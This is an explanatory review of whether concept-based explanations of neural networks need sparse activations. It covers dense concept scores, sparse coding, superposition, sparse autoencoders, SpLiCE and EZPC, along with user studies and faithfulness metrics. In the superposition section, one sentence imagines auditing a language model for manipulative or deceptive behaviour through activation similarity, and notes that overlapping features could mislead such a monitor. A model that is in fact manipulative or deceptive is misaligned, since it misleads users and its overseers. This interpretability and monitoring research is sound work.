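# Dense and sparse concept activations: whether explanations of neural networks need sparsity to be faithful

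## What concept scores, sparse codes and faithfulness are

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network computed in terms that a person can name. An image classifier that labels a photograph "cardinal" first turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, hardly any of which means anything by itself. The explanation replaces these numbers with named concepts and their amounts, such as how much red crest or short beak there is. Researchers disagree about how many concepts may be active at once. Some hold that an explanation must use only a few to be readable and true to the network. Others accept hundreds, provided the explanation ranks them by how much each one mattered. A third group argues that networks themselves use dense signals, which a short code misrepresents.

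Much of the quarrel rests on a small piece of linear algebra. Call the list of numbers at some layer the activation vector, v. A concept dictionary D is a set of m directions d₁, …, dₘ in the same space, each of length one and each standing for one concept. The quick way to re-express v in those terms is to take its dot product with every direction:

sⱼ = dⱼ · v

These are dense concept scores. Each score ignores all the others, and practically none of them comes out at exactly zero. The slower way is to look for a sparse code, a set of weights z, none of them negative and nearly all of them exactly zero, for which

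v ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the concepts compete. Once "beach" has accounted for part of v, "sea" gets only what is left over.

If v really is such a sum and the directions are all perpendicular, the scores and the weights are the same numbers. When directions overlap, they are not. Putting Dz in place of v gives

sᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) zⱼ

so a dense score is the concept's own weight plus spillover from every active concept that points in a similar direction. Suppose "beach" and "sea" have a cosine of 0.7 and v is exactly the beach direction. The dense scores are 1 for beach and 0.7 for sea; the sparse code is 1 and 0. Neither answer is an error. The sparse code is a hypothesis about what the activation is made of: beach, and nothing else. The 0.7 is a fact about the geometry, and a later layer whose weights lie along the sea direction will receive 0.7 whether or not the picture has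 any sea in it.

Concept directions must overlap once there are more concepts than the vector has entries. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use the word superposition for this arrangement, in which concepts add up linearly but their directions are not all perpendicular. Infinitely many weightings can then rebuild the same v, and sparsity is used to choose among them. Compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing behind the idea, gives a condition under which the choice is right. If at most K of the m concepts are active, a vector with p entries is enough to recover them with high probability, as long as p exceeds a constant times K log(m/K). For 20 active concepts out of 15,000, that expression comes to about 130, before the constant. If the network actually combined 300 concepts rather than 20, the same procedure can still return a short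 but incorrect code.

Finding the best sparse code exactly is intractable in general, so practitioners usually minimise ‖v − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ instead. The second term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also makes the weights that remain nonzero somewhat too small.

### Where the directions come from

OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that place pictures and phrases in one embedding space, with matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP embeds the candidate labels and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. The text encoder turns any phrase into a direction, so a list of phrases can serve as a concept dictionary. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026)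 used 4,751 phrases that GPT-3 had generated from ImageNet class names. The average cosine between two of those directions was 0.69, so the toy example above is realistic. It rose to 0.75 after they adjusted the directions to reproduce CLIP's predictions. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* that images and captions occupy two separate cones in the shared space, and that cosines between an image and a caption are much nearer zero. The high cosines between phrases therefore don't mean that an image scores 0.69 on every concept.

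In a concept bottleneck model, one layer of the classifier turns the activation into concept scores, typically by taking its dot product with each concept direction and applying a sigmoid, which maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A linear layer then predicts the class from those scores alone. In the original version, people label the training images for each concept. Later versions work without these labels and take their directions from CLIP's text encoder or a sparse autoencoder. The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage.

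A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from activations alone. An encoder computes z = ReLU(Wv + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds v as Dz. Training reduces the error in rebuilding v, while a penalty or a hard cap keeps the number of active latents (nonzero entries of z) small. The latents have no labels, so people or language models have to name them afterwards. Klindt and colleagues describe the encoder as a shortcut that estimates in one step the code that sparse coding would find by solving an optimisation problem for each input. They cite a proof that an encoder this simple cannot always recover the best code.

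Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders as two ways of choosing a dictionary. Each produces a set of directions with non-negative weights, so the activations it can express form a cone. Human concepts and the classification task determine the cone for a bottleneck model, while reconstruction and sparsity determine it for a sparse autoencoder. This view fits raw dot products less well because they can be negative. It still shows that using human concepts is a separate decision from using few of them. A sigmoid never outputs an exact zero, so nothing in the basic bottleneck design makes its scores sparse. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't determine a unique dictionary, since small changes to an autoencoder's sparsity level, size or training can produce a very different set of directions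 with about the same error.

### Three places where sparsity can sit

Many concept-based classifiers end in a sum. The score of class k is

yₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ

plus a constant, where aⱼ is the activation of concept j (a dense score or a sparse weight, as the case may be) and wⱼₖ is the weight that connects the concept to the class. The product cⱼ = aⱼwⱼₖ is the concept's contribution. The word "sparse" may then refer to any of these:

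- The activations for one input. The usual count is L0, the number of aⱼ that are not zero.
- The weights from concepts to classes. The usual count is effective concepts per class, the number of non-zero weights divided by the number of classes.
- The list that the reader sees. Its length is n, and whoever designs the display picks n.

A contribution is non-zero only if both the concept's activation and its weight for the class are non-zero. The number of non-zero terms in the sum is therefore at most the L0 of the activations or the number of non-zero weights for the class, whichever is smaller. If a bottleneck model has five non-zero weights for a class, that class's score can be fully explained with at most five terms, however dense the concept scores are. A code with 20 active entries gives at most 20 terms, even if every concept connects to every class. A top-n list, which shows the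 n concepts with the largest contributions, may cover the whole sum or only a small part of it.

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these as the same thing. A finding that people cannot take in more than a few dozen concepts is relevant to how long the list should be, but it doesn't settle how many concepts may be active behind it. Ozdemir and colleagues, who argue that explanations do not need sparsity, report that an image activates 490 concepts on average, with a median of 190. They call a concept active when its contribution is above 0.01, so they are counting sizeable products. The L0 of the underlying scores would be close to the full 4,751, and the list they show has ten entries.

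Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, measure sparsity as the share of activations near zero. In a large dictionary, a high share can still leave many concepts active. If 99 percent of 4,751 concepts are near zero, 48 are still active. Wang and colleagues also distinguish sparsity, which describes the code for one input, from parsimony, which means that the dictionary as a whole has few concepts and no redundant ones. In one of their examples, three images use one concept each from a dictionary of four, so every image has a sparse code, but the fourth concept is redundant because its direction is the average of the other three. In another, each of three images mixes two concepts from a dictionary of three. None of the concepts is redundant, but two thirds of the entries are active for every image.

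The two goals often conflict. A method that sorts all inputs into clusters and names each input's cluster has an L0 of exactly 1, but it may need a great many clusters to describe inputs precisely. SpLiCE is a less extreme example, with 10 to 30 active concepts from a vocabulary of 15,000.

### Faithful, correct, readable

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network itself computed. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn the definition into a measurement. They hand the explanation E(x) to a rule s, the surrogate, which has to produce the class scores from the explanation alone, and they compare the result with the network's real output φ(x):

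Faith(E) = the average over inputs x of the distance between φ(x) and s(E(x))

A smaller distance means a more faithful explanation. The rule s must be simple because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do in their head. If s were a neural network, an explanation could score well without helping the reader understand how the concepts lead to the answer. Kumar and Ahuja also want the comparison to cover every class, since an explanation can get the winning class's score right and all the others wrong.

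Wang and colleagues use a looser test. They fit a logistic regression from the concept activations to the network's predicted label and report its accuracy. High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the network used those concepts to produce it.

Correctness is a separate matter: whether the named concepts are really present in the input, or really characterise the class, whatever the network did. So is readability, which depends on the length of the explanation and on whether its words mean anything to the person reading. Ozdemir and colleagues supply a case where the first two come apart. For an image of the class "sea", their method listed "a hammock" among the ten largest contributions, and no hammock is visible in the picture. The hammock term was nonetheless in the sum that produced the score, so the list reported the computation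 properly. The fault lay in the computation, which counted something that goes with the seaside as evidence for this particular stretch of water. Striking the hammock from the list would make the explanation more correct and less faithful. (The sum in question belongs to their concept-based stand-in for CLIP's classifier, and how closely that tracks CLIP is a further question.)

An explanation can also be easy to read but unfaithful. DeYoung and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that mark the passages behind their answers. They call a marked passage plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on it, so a plausible passage can have had no influence on the answer. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) finds that passages chosen by people, the usual gold standard, do not necessarily do well on the standard tests of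 faithfulness.

### Scoring a short list

Those tests carry over from passages to concepts. Let A be all the concepts, T the top-n list, and yₖ(S) the output for the predicted class when only the concepts in S stay active. Then

comprehensiveness = yₖ(A) − yₖ(A without T)

sufficiency = yₖ(A) − yₖ(T)

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the listed concepts should weaken the prediction. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because the prediction should weaken only slightly when just those concepts are kept. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

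Coverage is the share of the total contribution that the list accounts for:

coverage = Σ(j in T) cⱼ / Σ(j in A) cⱼ

When the output is a sum of contributions, all three measures contain the same information. Comprehensiveness is coverage times the total, and sufficiency is the remainder. This equivalence no longer holds when the output is a probability or a label. For example, a list with low coverage can preserve the label if removing everything else lowers the rival classes' scores more than the predicted class's score.

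Negative contributions make coverage easy to misread. Suppose four concepts contribute 4, 3, 2 and −5, for a total of 4. The top two add up to 7, which is a coverage of 175 percent. With absolute values, the same two concepts cover 7 out of 14, or 50 percent. Readers therefore need to know which calculation was used to interpret a coverage figure.

The length of the list also matters. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the passages that people marked, or averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. On movie reviews, the words picked by LIME, a widely used attribution method, scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for randomly selected words.

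Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion tests altogether, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it. For example, when concept directions overlap, deleting "sea" from an activation leaves a good part of it in "beach". Deletion may also produce an activation unlike any the network receives in normal use, and a non-linear network can behave erratically on such activations. The second problem matters less when everything after the concepts is a plain sum, but the first remains.

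Different tests can also rank the same explanations differently. An alternative to *ERASER*'s two measures counts how many of the important words one must remove before the decision changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which the explanations that did best on that count could have the worst sufficiency.

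## The case that explanations need sparse concepts

Several methods use CLIP to score an image against every concept in a list, then pass all the scores to a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues consider the result uninterpretable because it is not sparse and some concepts get negative weights. Three arguments support this view. First, people can weigh only a few concepts at a time. Second, networks may encode concepts in a way that only a sparse code can decode. Third, when concepts overlap, a method needs a rule for which of them gets the credit. Each argument needs its own evidence, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

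### What readers can handle

Bhalla and colleagues cite a limit of 32 concepts for readers. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed this limit in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, after noticing that published methods used far more, with 112 concepts in a bottleneck model for bird species and 660 and 1,197 in two other methods. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, and the fourth got only ten example images for each class.

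Each participant saw ten photographs. In the concept groups, participants marked every listed concept as present or absent, and the interface added up a score from those marks for each of four candidate classes. Participants then picked the class they thought the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy at predicting the model's output |
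|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of what was in the picture. But their accuracy at predicting the model barely changed (random guessing would give 25 percent), and it varied a lot between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. This is partly because the interface added up the contributions, so nobody had to weigh 32 of them in their head, which is the task people supposedly cannot do. Participants also had four times as many boxes to tick, so the extra time is unsurprising.

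The limit of 32 therefore rests mainly on recognition and preference. In a second task, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model, and asked which they preferred. Of the participants, 28 percent chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16 and 21 percent chose 32. Only 6 percent chose 64, although some participants said they cared most about correctness. The authors expect that a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list than a lay reader would.

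A much larger effect appears in work on a different kind of sparsity. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left a trained network as it was except for its final linear layer. They refitted that layer with an elastic net, which adds this penalty on the weights β to the prediction error:

λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁]

The absolute-value term drives most weights to exactly zero. An ordinary final layer for ImageNet uses all 2,048 of the network's deep features for every class. Wong and colleagues used 20 to 30 per class, and accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

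They then tested whether people could predict the model's output. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, annotators saw five features with substantial weight for the class. The features had no names, so each was shown as a synthetic picture that strongly activated it, with its weight underneath. Without knowing the class, annotators chose which of three photographs best matched the features. Their choice counted as correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over about 1,000 tasks per model, they were correct 63.0 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 percent with the dense one, where chance is 33.3 percent. The gap was similar when the correct photograph belonged to another class (57.3 against 30.6 percent), so annotators were doing more than recognising the object.

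Both groups saw five features, so the length of the list cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on how much of the model's evidence those five features make up. The sparse layer in this experiment used 39 features per class on average, while the dense layer spread its weight over far more. Wong and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ten features with the largest weights. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 74.0 to 58.5 percent for the dense layer, but only from 72.2 to 69.8 percent for the sparse one. In a language model that judges whether a film review is positive, the dense layer's top five features scored 53.1 percent, barely above chance, while all the remaining features together scored 91.3 percent.

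This is the best evidence that a short list drawn from a dense sum can mislead its reader, but it has two gaps. The annotators saw a random sample of the important features, whereas a top-n list would have shown the most important ones. The numerical check ranked features by weight alone, so it could miss a feature with a modest weight but an activation large enough to dominate a particular prediction. Ranking by contribution would catch such a feature. The pattern also didn't hold on a ten-class scene dataset, where the dense layer did as well with its top ten features (83.6 percent) as with all of them (83.3 percent).

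Sparse layers helped Wong and colleagues find faults. Toxic-BERT, a classifier of abusive comments, was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as a sign of abuse. In the features that the sparse layer used to detect toxicity, 27 percent of the prominent words referred to such groups. In the dense layer's ten most heavily weighted features, only 7.5 percent did, few enough for an inspector to miss the problem. Wong and colleagues also examined a version that its developers had retrained to remove the bias. In that version, identity words appeared as evidence *against* toxicity, and adding "christianity" to a toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just under the threshold.

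Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study in which participants compared explanations of twenty correctly classified ImageNet images. They rated SpLiCE's explanations significantly higher than those of two earlier methods for relevance to the image and for informativeness. But every explanation showed six concepts, so the study compares the concepts each method produces and doesn't test how many a reader can use.

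Klindt and colleagues collect the results of older experiments that tested whether a single entry of a code has a recognisable meaning. In the word intrusion task, annotators see the words that score highest on one dimension of a word embedding, mixed with one that doesn't belong, and try to spot it. In work by Faruqui and co-workers, annotators succeeded 57 percent of the time on the raw dimensions and 71 percent after sparse coding. Murphy and co-workers reported a rise from 46 to 92 percent when they replaced a standard dense factorisation with a sparse, non-negative one. These gains in the coherence of individual entries suggest that sparsity is more than a convenience for the reader, and the superposition hypothesis is a possible explanation for them.

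### More concepts than dimensions

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this by assigning concepts to nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other only slightly. This works because most concepts are absent most of the time. Few photographs contain a dog's snout, and few words of text refer to Martin Luther King, so two concepts that would interfere seldom occur together.

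Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to watch this happen. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller hidden vector and tries to restore it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity, S. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

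The pentagon shows why the scheme works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the dot products of h with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative values and a small negative bias removes the two values of 0.31, leaving only feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets a dot product of 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.62. A sparse solver would also return feature 2, because the sum of directions 1 and 3 points exactly along direction 2, with length 0.62, and using one feature is sparser than using two. Sparse coding therefore undoes superposition only if the features are sparse enough for the space available.

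Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for the simpler case in which the network has no ReLU. Up to details, training then minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises when their directions overlap, and without a ReLU it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is active. The sparser the data, the more often that is the case, and the more features the network can profitably squeeze in.

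The overlaps Wⱼ · Wᵢ are the same quantities as the dᵢ · dⱼ that cause spillover in dense concept scores. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how they grow as features are packed into fewer dimensions. Elhage and colleagues consider dense scores unsafe for this reason. For example, an auditor might check whether a language model is being manipulative by computing the cosine between its current activation and the activations from known examples of deception. Under superposition, unrelated features can have positive dot products, so a high cosine may have nothing to do with deception. Elhage and colleagues propose finding the full set of feature directions and using compressed sensing to recover which features are active.

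Sparse autoencoders attempt this. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the usual sparse-coding objective, averaged over a large collection of activations:

‖v − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each part corresponds to a part of the hypothesis. D has more columns than v has entries because the network is supposed to store more concepts than it has dimensions. The reconstruction Dz is a weighted sum because concepts are supposed to add up, and the penalty is there because only a few are supposed to be active at once. The columns of D have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking z and scaling up D to compensate. Elhage and colleagues foresaw two difficulties. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the data for a large language model would amount to something like millions of neurons by billions of words.

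The objective doesn't include the network's output, so it rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing whatever takes up most of v, whether or not later layers use it. It also pushes the code towards sparsity for any activations, including ones that no small set of concepts produced. Sparsity alone is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis, but a code that is both sparse and accurate is some evidence, especially if its entries turn out to have clear meanings.

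It remains hard to say how much superposition real networks contain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring it exactly requires knowing the true features, which are known only in toy models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the diagram of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer, and notes that dense or very important features tend to get cleaner directions of their own. So even under this theory, a network could have some dense features alongside many sparse ones.

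The evidence that concepts add up is better. Klindt and colleagues added an image network's vectors for an elephant and a pink ball, and the sum was close to the network's vector for a picture of both. The same was true for photographs of a dog and a cat, and the effect was statistically significant across ten further examples. Adding the raw pixels gave no such match. Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated CLIP's vector for the result with a weighted sum of its vectors for the two images. The weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, near the 0.5 of a simple average, and the cosine between the weighted sum and the real vector was about 0.76. These tests support the claim that an activation is a sum, but they don't show how many terms the sum has.

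A separate line of research also finds sparsity in trained networks, but in a different place. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, use "concept" for a group of input variables that have an effect only when they all occur together, such as the words "take", "it" and "easy" in a sentence that means "calm down". They measure the effect of a group S by masking parts of the input:

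w(S) = Σ over subsets S′ of S of (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′)

Here v(S′) is the network's output when only the variables in S′ are visible. For two words a and b, the effect is v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing), which is what the pair contributes beyond its individual words. Ren and colleagues prove that summing the effects of all 2ⁿ groups reproduces the network's output for all 2ⁿ ways of masking the input. This follows from algebra and holds for any function. Empirically, most of the effects are close to zero, and 10 to 100 groups are usually enough to approximate the output.

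The result makes it more plausible that a network's behaviour on one input has a short description. It supports sparse codes less than the shared vocabulary might lead readers to think, because these groups are combinations of words or image regions, not directions in an activation space. The number of groups also depends on the values that replace masked variables, which Ren and colleagues tuned to make the effects sparser.

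### Making overlapping concepts compete

The remaining argument does not depend on how networks store information. If "beach", "sea", "coast" and "sand" all have high dense scores, a reader cannot tell which of them the picture contains. A sparse solver describes the picture with only a few concepts and gives the rest a score of zero, so similar concepts are less likely to all score highly. SpLiCE applies this approach to CLIP, using a dictionary of ordinary words.

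To build SpLiCE's dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues took the most frequent single words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400m, a set of 400 million captioned images on which most versions of CLIP train. They removed pornographic material, pruned the list until no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose vector was almost the average of its two words' vectors. This left 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases. Rocchi and colleagues contrast this with methods that learn their dictionary from data. SpLiCE's dictionary is fixed in advance, so every weight corresponds to a known word or phrase.

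Because CLIP's images and texts lie in two cones, Bhalla and colleagues next subtract the average image vector from each image and the average concept vector from each concept, then rescale everything to length one. The average cosine is then about zero within each kind of data and between the two. Centring also removes much of the overlap between concepts. Antonyms such as "day" and "night" have an average cosine of 0.72 in raw CLIP space and 0.14 after centring. Centring seems to remove little meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector, they got words like "flickr" and "posed", which fit almost any photograph.

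Finally, with C for the centred dictionary and z for the centred image vector, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero

The method bans negative weights because "minus tiger" isn't a concept that anyone uses, and even the CLIP embeddings of antonyms don't point in opposite directions. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly better, but the concepts then matched human captions less well.

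Concepts compete because, at the solution, a concept has a weight of zero unless its dot product with the unexplained part of the image, z − Cw, reaches λ. Suppose again that "beach" and "sea" have a cosine of 0.7, and that λ = 0.25. If the image vector is exactly the beach direction, "beach" gets a weight of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the beach direction unexplained. The dot product of that remainder with "sea" is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, which is less than λ, so "sea" stays at zero even though its dense score is 0.7.

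Suppose the picture does contain sea, half as much as beach. The dense scores are 0.97 for beach and 0.86 for sea, which makes the two look almost equally prominent. The sparse weights are 0.57 and 0.21. The penalty has shrunk both, but they reflect the difference much better. The penalty can also remove concepts that are present. If there is less than about a sixth as much sea as beach, "sea" drops out entirely, and a reader of the sparse code cannot tell this picture from one without any sea.

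In practice a penalty of 0.2 to 0.3 left Bhalla and colleagues with 5 to 20 concepts per image. To measure what this costs, they rebuilt CLIP's vector from the sparse weights and used it for classification. These are their zero-shot accuracies with 20 to 35 concepts:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

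The loss in accuracy ranges from zero to nine points. With 512 active concepts there is no loss: ImageNet accuracy is 0.552 for both the original and rebuilt vectors, and CIFAR100 accuracy is 0.750 for the originals and 0.768 for the rebuilt ones. But CLIP's vector has 512 entries, so a code with 512 active concepts is no shorter than the vector itself. Bhalla and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the original CLIP vectors and tested it on the rebuilt ones. On CIFAR100 it scored 0.96 with 3 or 6 concepts and 0.97 with 23 or 117, which matches its score on the original vectors. Because the score barely changes between 3 and 117 concepts, this test is a poor guide to how many concepts an explanation needs.

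Accuracy also depends on the vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words cannot describe, and adding the class names to the dictionary improved performance considerably. This is a reasonable fix for a classifier, but it explains little if the main concept behind a prediction is the class name itself.

The rebuilt vectors are not close to the originals. Measured by cosine similarity, the word dictionary often did no better than 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's vectors, which they believe also encode things without semantic content, such as incidental details of lighting or camera position. If they are right, SpLiCE keeps the semantic content and discards the rest. The high zero-shot accuracy is consistent with this explanation, but accuracy could also be high if the discarded part contained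 information that these tasks don't require. Someone who wants to know everything CLIP computed would have to examine that part too.

Competition between concepts should make each one easier to remove, because fewer related concepts respond to the same evidence. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They also used a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Removing "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest" raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 0.48 to 0.60. They do not report the same edits on dense scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The number of terms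 removed also shows that even a sparse code can spread one idea over several entries across a set of images.

### How far each argument reaches

A limit on what readers can take in restricts only the length of the list they see, and the ten-entry lists of Ozdemir and colleagues are already within that limit. The experiments by Wong and colleagues support a somewhat stronger requirement, that each class be connected to few features so that the features shown provide most of the evidence. But their activations were as dense as in any ordinary network, so the experiments provide no support for a sparse code.

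The superposition argument supports the claim that faithful explanations need sparse concepts. If an activation is the sum of a few concept directions, the sparse weights are what the network stored, and the dense scores are those weights distorted by overlap between the directions. A long list of dense scores would then be inaccurate as well as tiring to read, and ranking the scores would not remove the distortion. This argument holds only if the concepts in that layer are sparse enough and the dictionary contains the directions the network uses, which a vocabulary of common English words may not.

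Competition between concepts supports a sparse code on weaker assumptions. It requires only that the concepts in the dictionary overlap and that the reader wants to know which of them are needed to describe the image. But this mostly bears on whether the explanation is correct about the image. Whether it is faithful to the network also depends on whether later layers respond to the overlap that the sparse code removes.

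## The case that ranking dense concept scores is enough

CLIP's zero-shot classifier responds to overlap between concepts, so an image vector that lies exactly along "beach" still gives the label "sea" a score of 0.7. A sparse code attributes that entire score to "beach", whereas EZPC, a method by Ozdemir and colleagues, divides it among all the concepts that respond. EZPC scores every concept for the image and for the label, multiplies the two scores, and shows the reader the ten concepts with the largest products. The researchers say explicitly that such an explanation needs no sparsity.

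### An exact sum over every concept

EZPC starts with CLIP's text vectors for its concept phrases, which form the columns d₁, …, dₘ of a matrix A. For an image vector v and a label vector tₖ, the class score is

yₖ = Σⱼ (dⱼ · v)(dⱼ · tₖ)

The first factor is the activation of concept j. The second serves as the weight that connects the concept to the class. Because this weight comes from the label's text, EZPC can score a new label without training a new classifier.

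The text vectors don't work as they are, because the sum above counts evidence shared by overlapping concepts more than once. Suppose the dictionary contains only "beach" and "sea", and the image vector is exactly the beach direction. CLIP scores the label "beach" at 1 and "sea" at 0.7. The sum gives 1 + 0.49 = 1.49 for "beach" and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for "sea", so the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09. With thousands of overlapping phrases, what they share can outweigh the differences between labels.

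Ozdemir and colleagues therefore train A, leaving CLIP itself unchanged, to minimise

matching loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The matching loss is the mean squared difference between the entries of A and the original text vectors, so it keeps each direction near its phrase's text vector. The reconstruction loss converts EZPC's and CLIP's class scores into probability distributions and measures the divergence between them. λ is 1 for most datasets and 5 for CUB (bird species) and Places365 (scenes). No term in the objective discourages the model from activating many concepts.

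An ablation on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, shows the effect of each loss. Training used images from 80 of the classes, and testing used all 100. The untrained text vectors correctly classified 1.3 percent of images from the 80 training classes and none from the other 20, as a classifier would if it gave every image the same label. The matching loss alone gave the same result, since it only holds A at its starting point. The reconstruction loss alone matched CLIP, with a harmonic mean of 0.693 for the accuracies on the two groups of classes. Using both losses gave 0.682.

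### Why many active concepts might do no harm

Ozdemir and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings spread information about an image over the whole vector, so we should expect hundreds of active concepts per image (mean 490, median 190). Because the score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, sorting them shows which concepts mattered most, and a sparsity penalty is unnecessary.

The density figures are weaker evidence for distributed embeddings than they look, because overlapping concept directions can produce dense scores even if the image vector combines only a handful of concepts. The figures also show that concepts are often active for images that don't depict them. The median concept is active for 494 of about 5,000 images, about as many as there are in ten of the hundred classes, yet the vocabulary includes phrases as specific as "a shark cage" and "a snake charmer".

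The claim about the exact sum is correct, but it would hold for any set of directions, including random ones. In matrix form the score is vᵀAAᵀtₖ, so it depends on A only through AAᵀ. Rotating the concept axes changes every contribution but leaves AAᵀ, and therefore every class score, the same. For example, suppose an image and a label both score 1 on "beak" and 0 on "fur", so the contributions are 1 and 0. If the two axes turn by 45 degrees but keep their names, the contributions become 0.5 and 0.5. The total is still 1, but half of it is now attributed to "fur". The matching loss is what ties each column of A to its phrase, so how meaningful the explanation is depends on how strong that tie is.

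Ranking contributions to one class's score also doesn't directly explain why that class scored highest. A concept that adds the same amount to every bird species' score can top the list for a cardinal without helping to distinguish it from a goldfinch. This is easy to fix by ranking contributions to the difference between two class scores, which is also an exact sum over concepts. Ozdemir and colleagues rank only contributions to the predicted class's score.

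### Accuracy, agreement and speed

The practical case for dense scores is that they preserve most of CLIP's performance. The table gives results for five datasets, with 80 percent of each dataset's classes used in training and the rest held out. Accuracy is again the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the training and held-out classes. The last column gives the share of images to which EZPC and CLIP assign the same label.

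| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE | EZPC's agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.270 | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.389 | 92.9% |
| CUB | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.070 | 84.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 72.4% |
| Places365 | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.282 | 79.9% |

EZPC comes within about one point of CLIP on four of the five datasets. The directions also transfer. After training on ImageNet-100, EZPC scored 0.515 on a test that combined its classes with CUB's birds, compared with 0.526 for CLIP.

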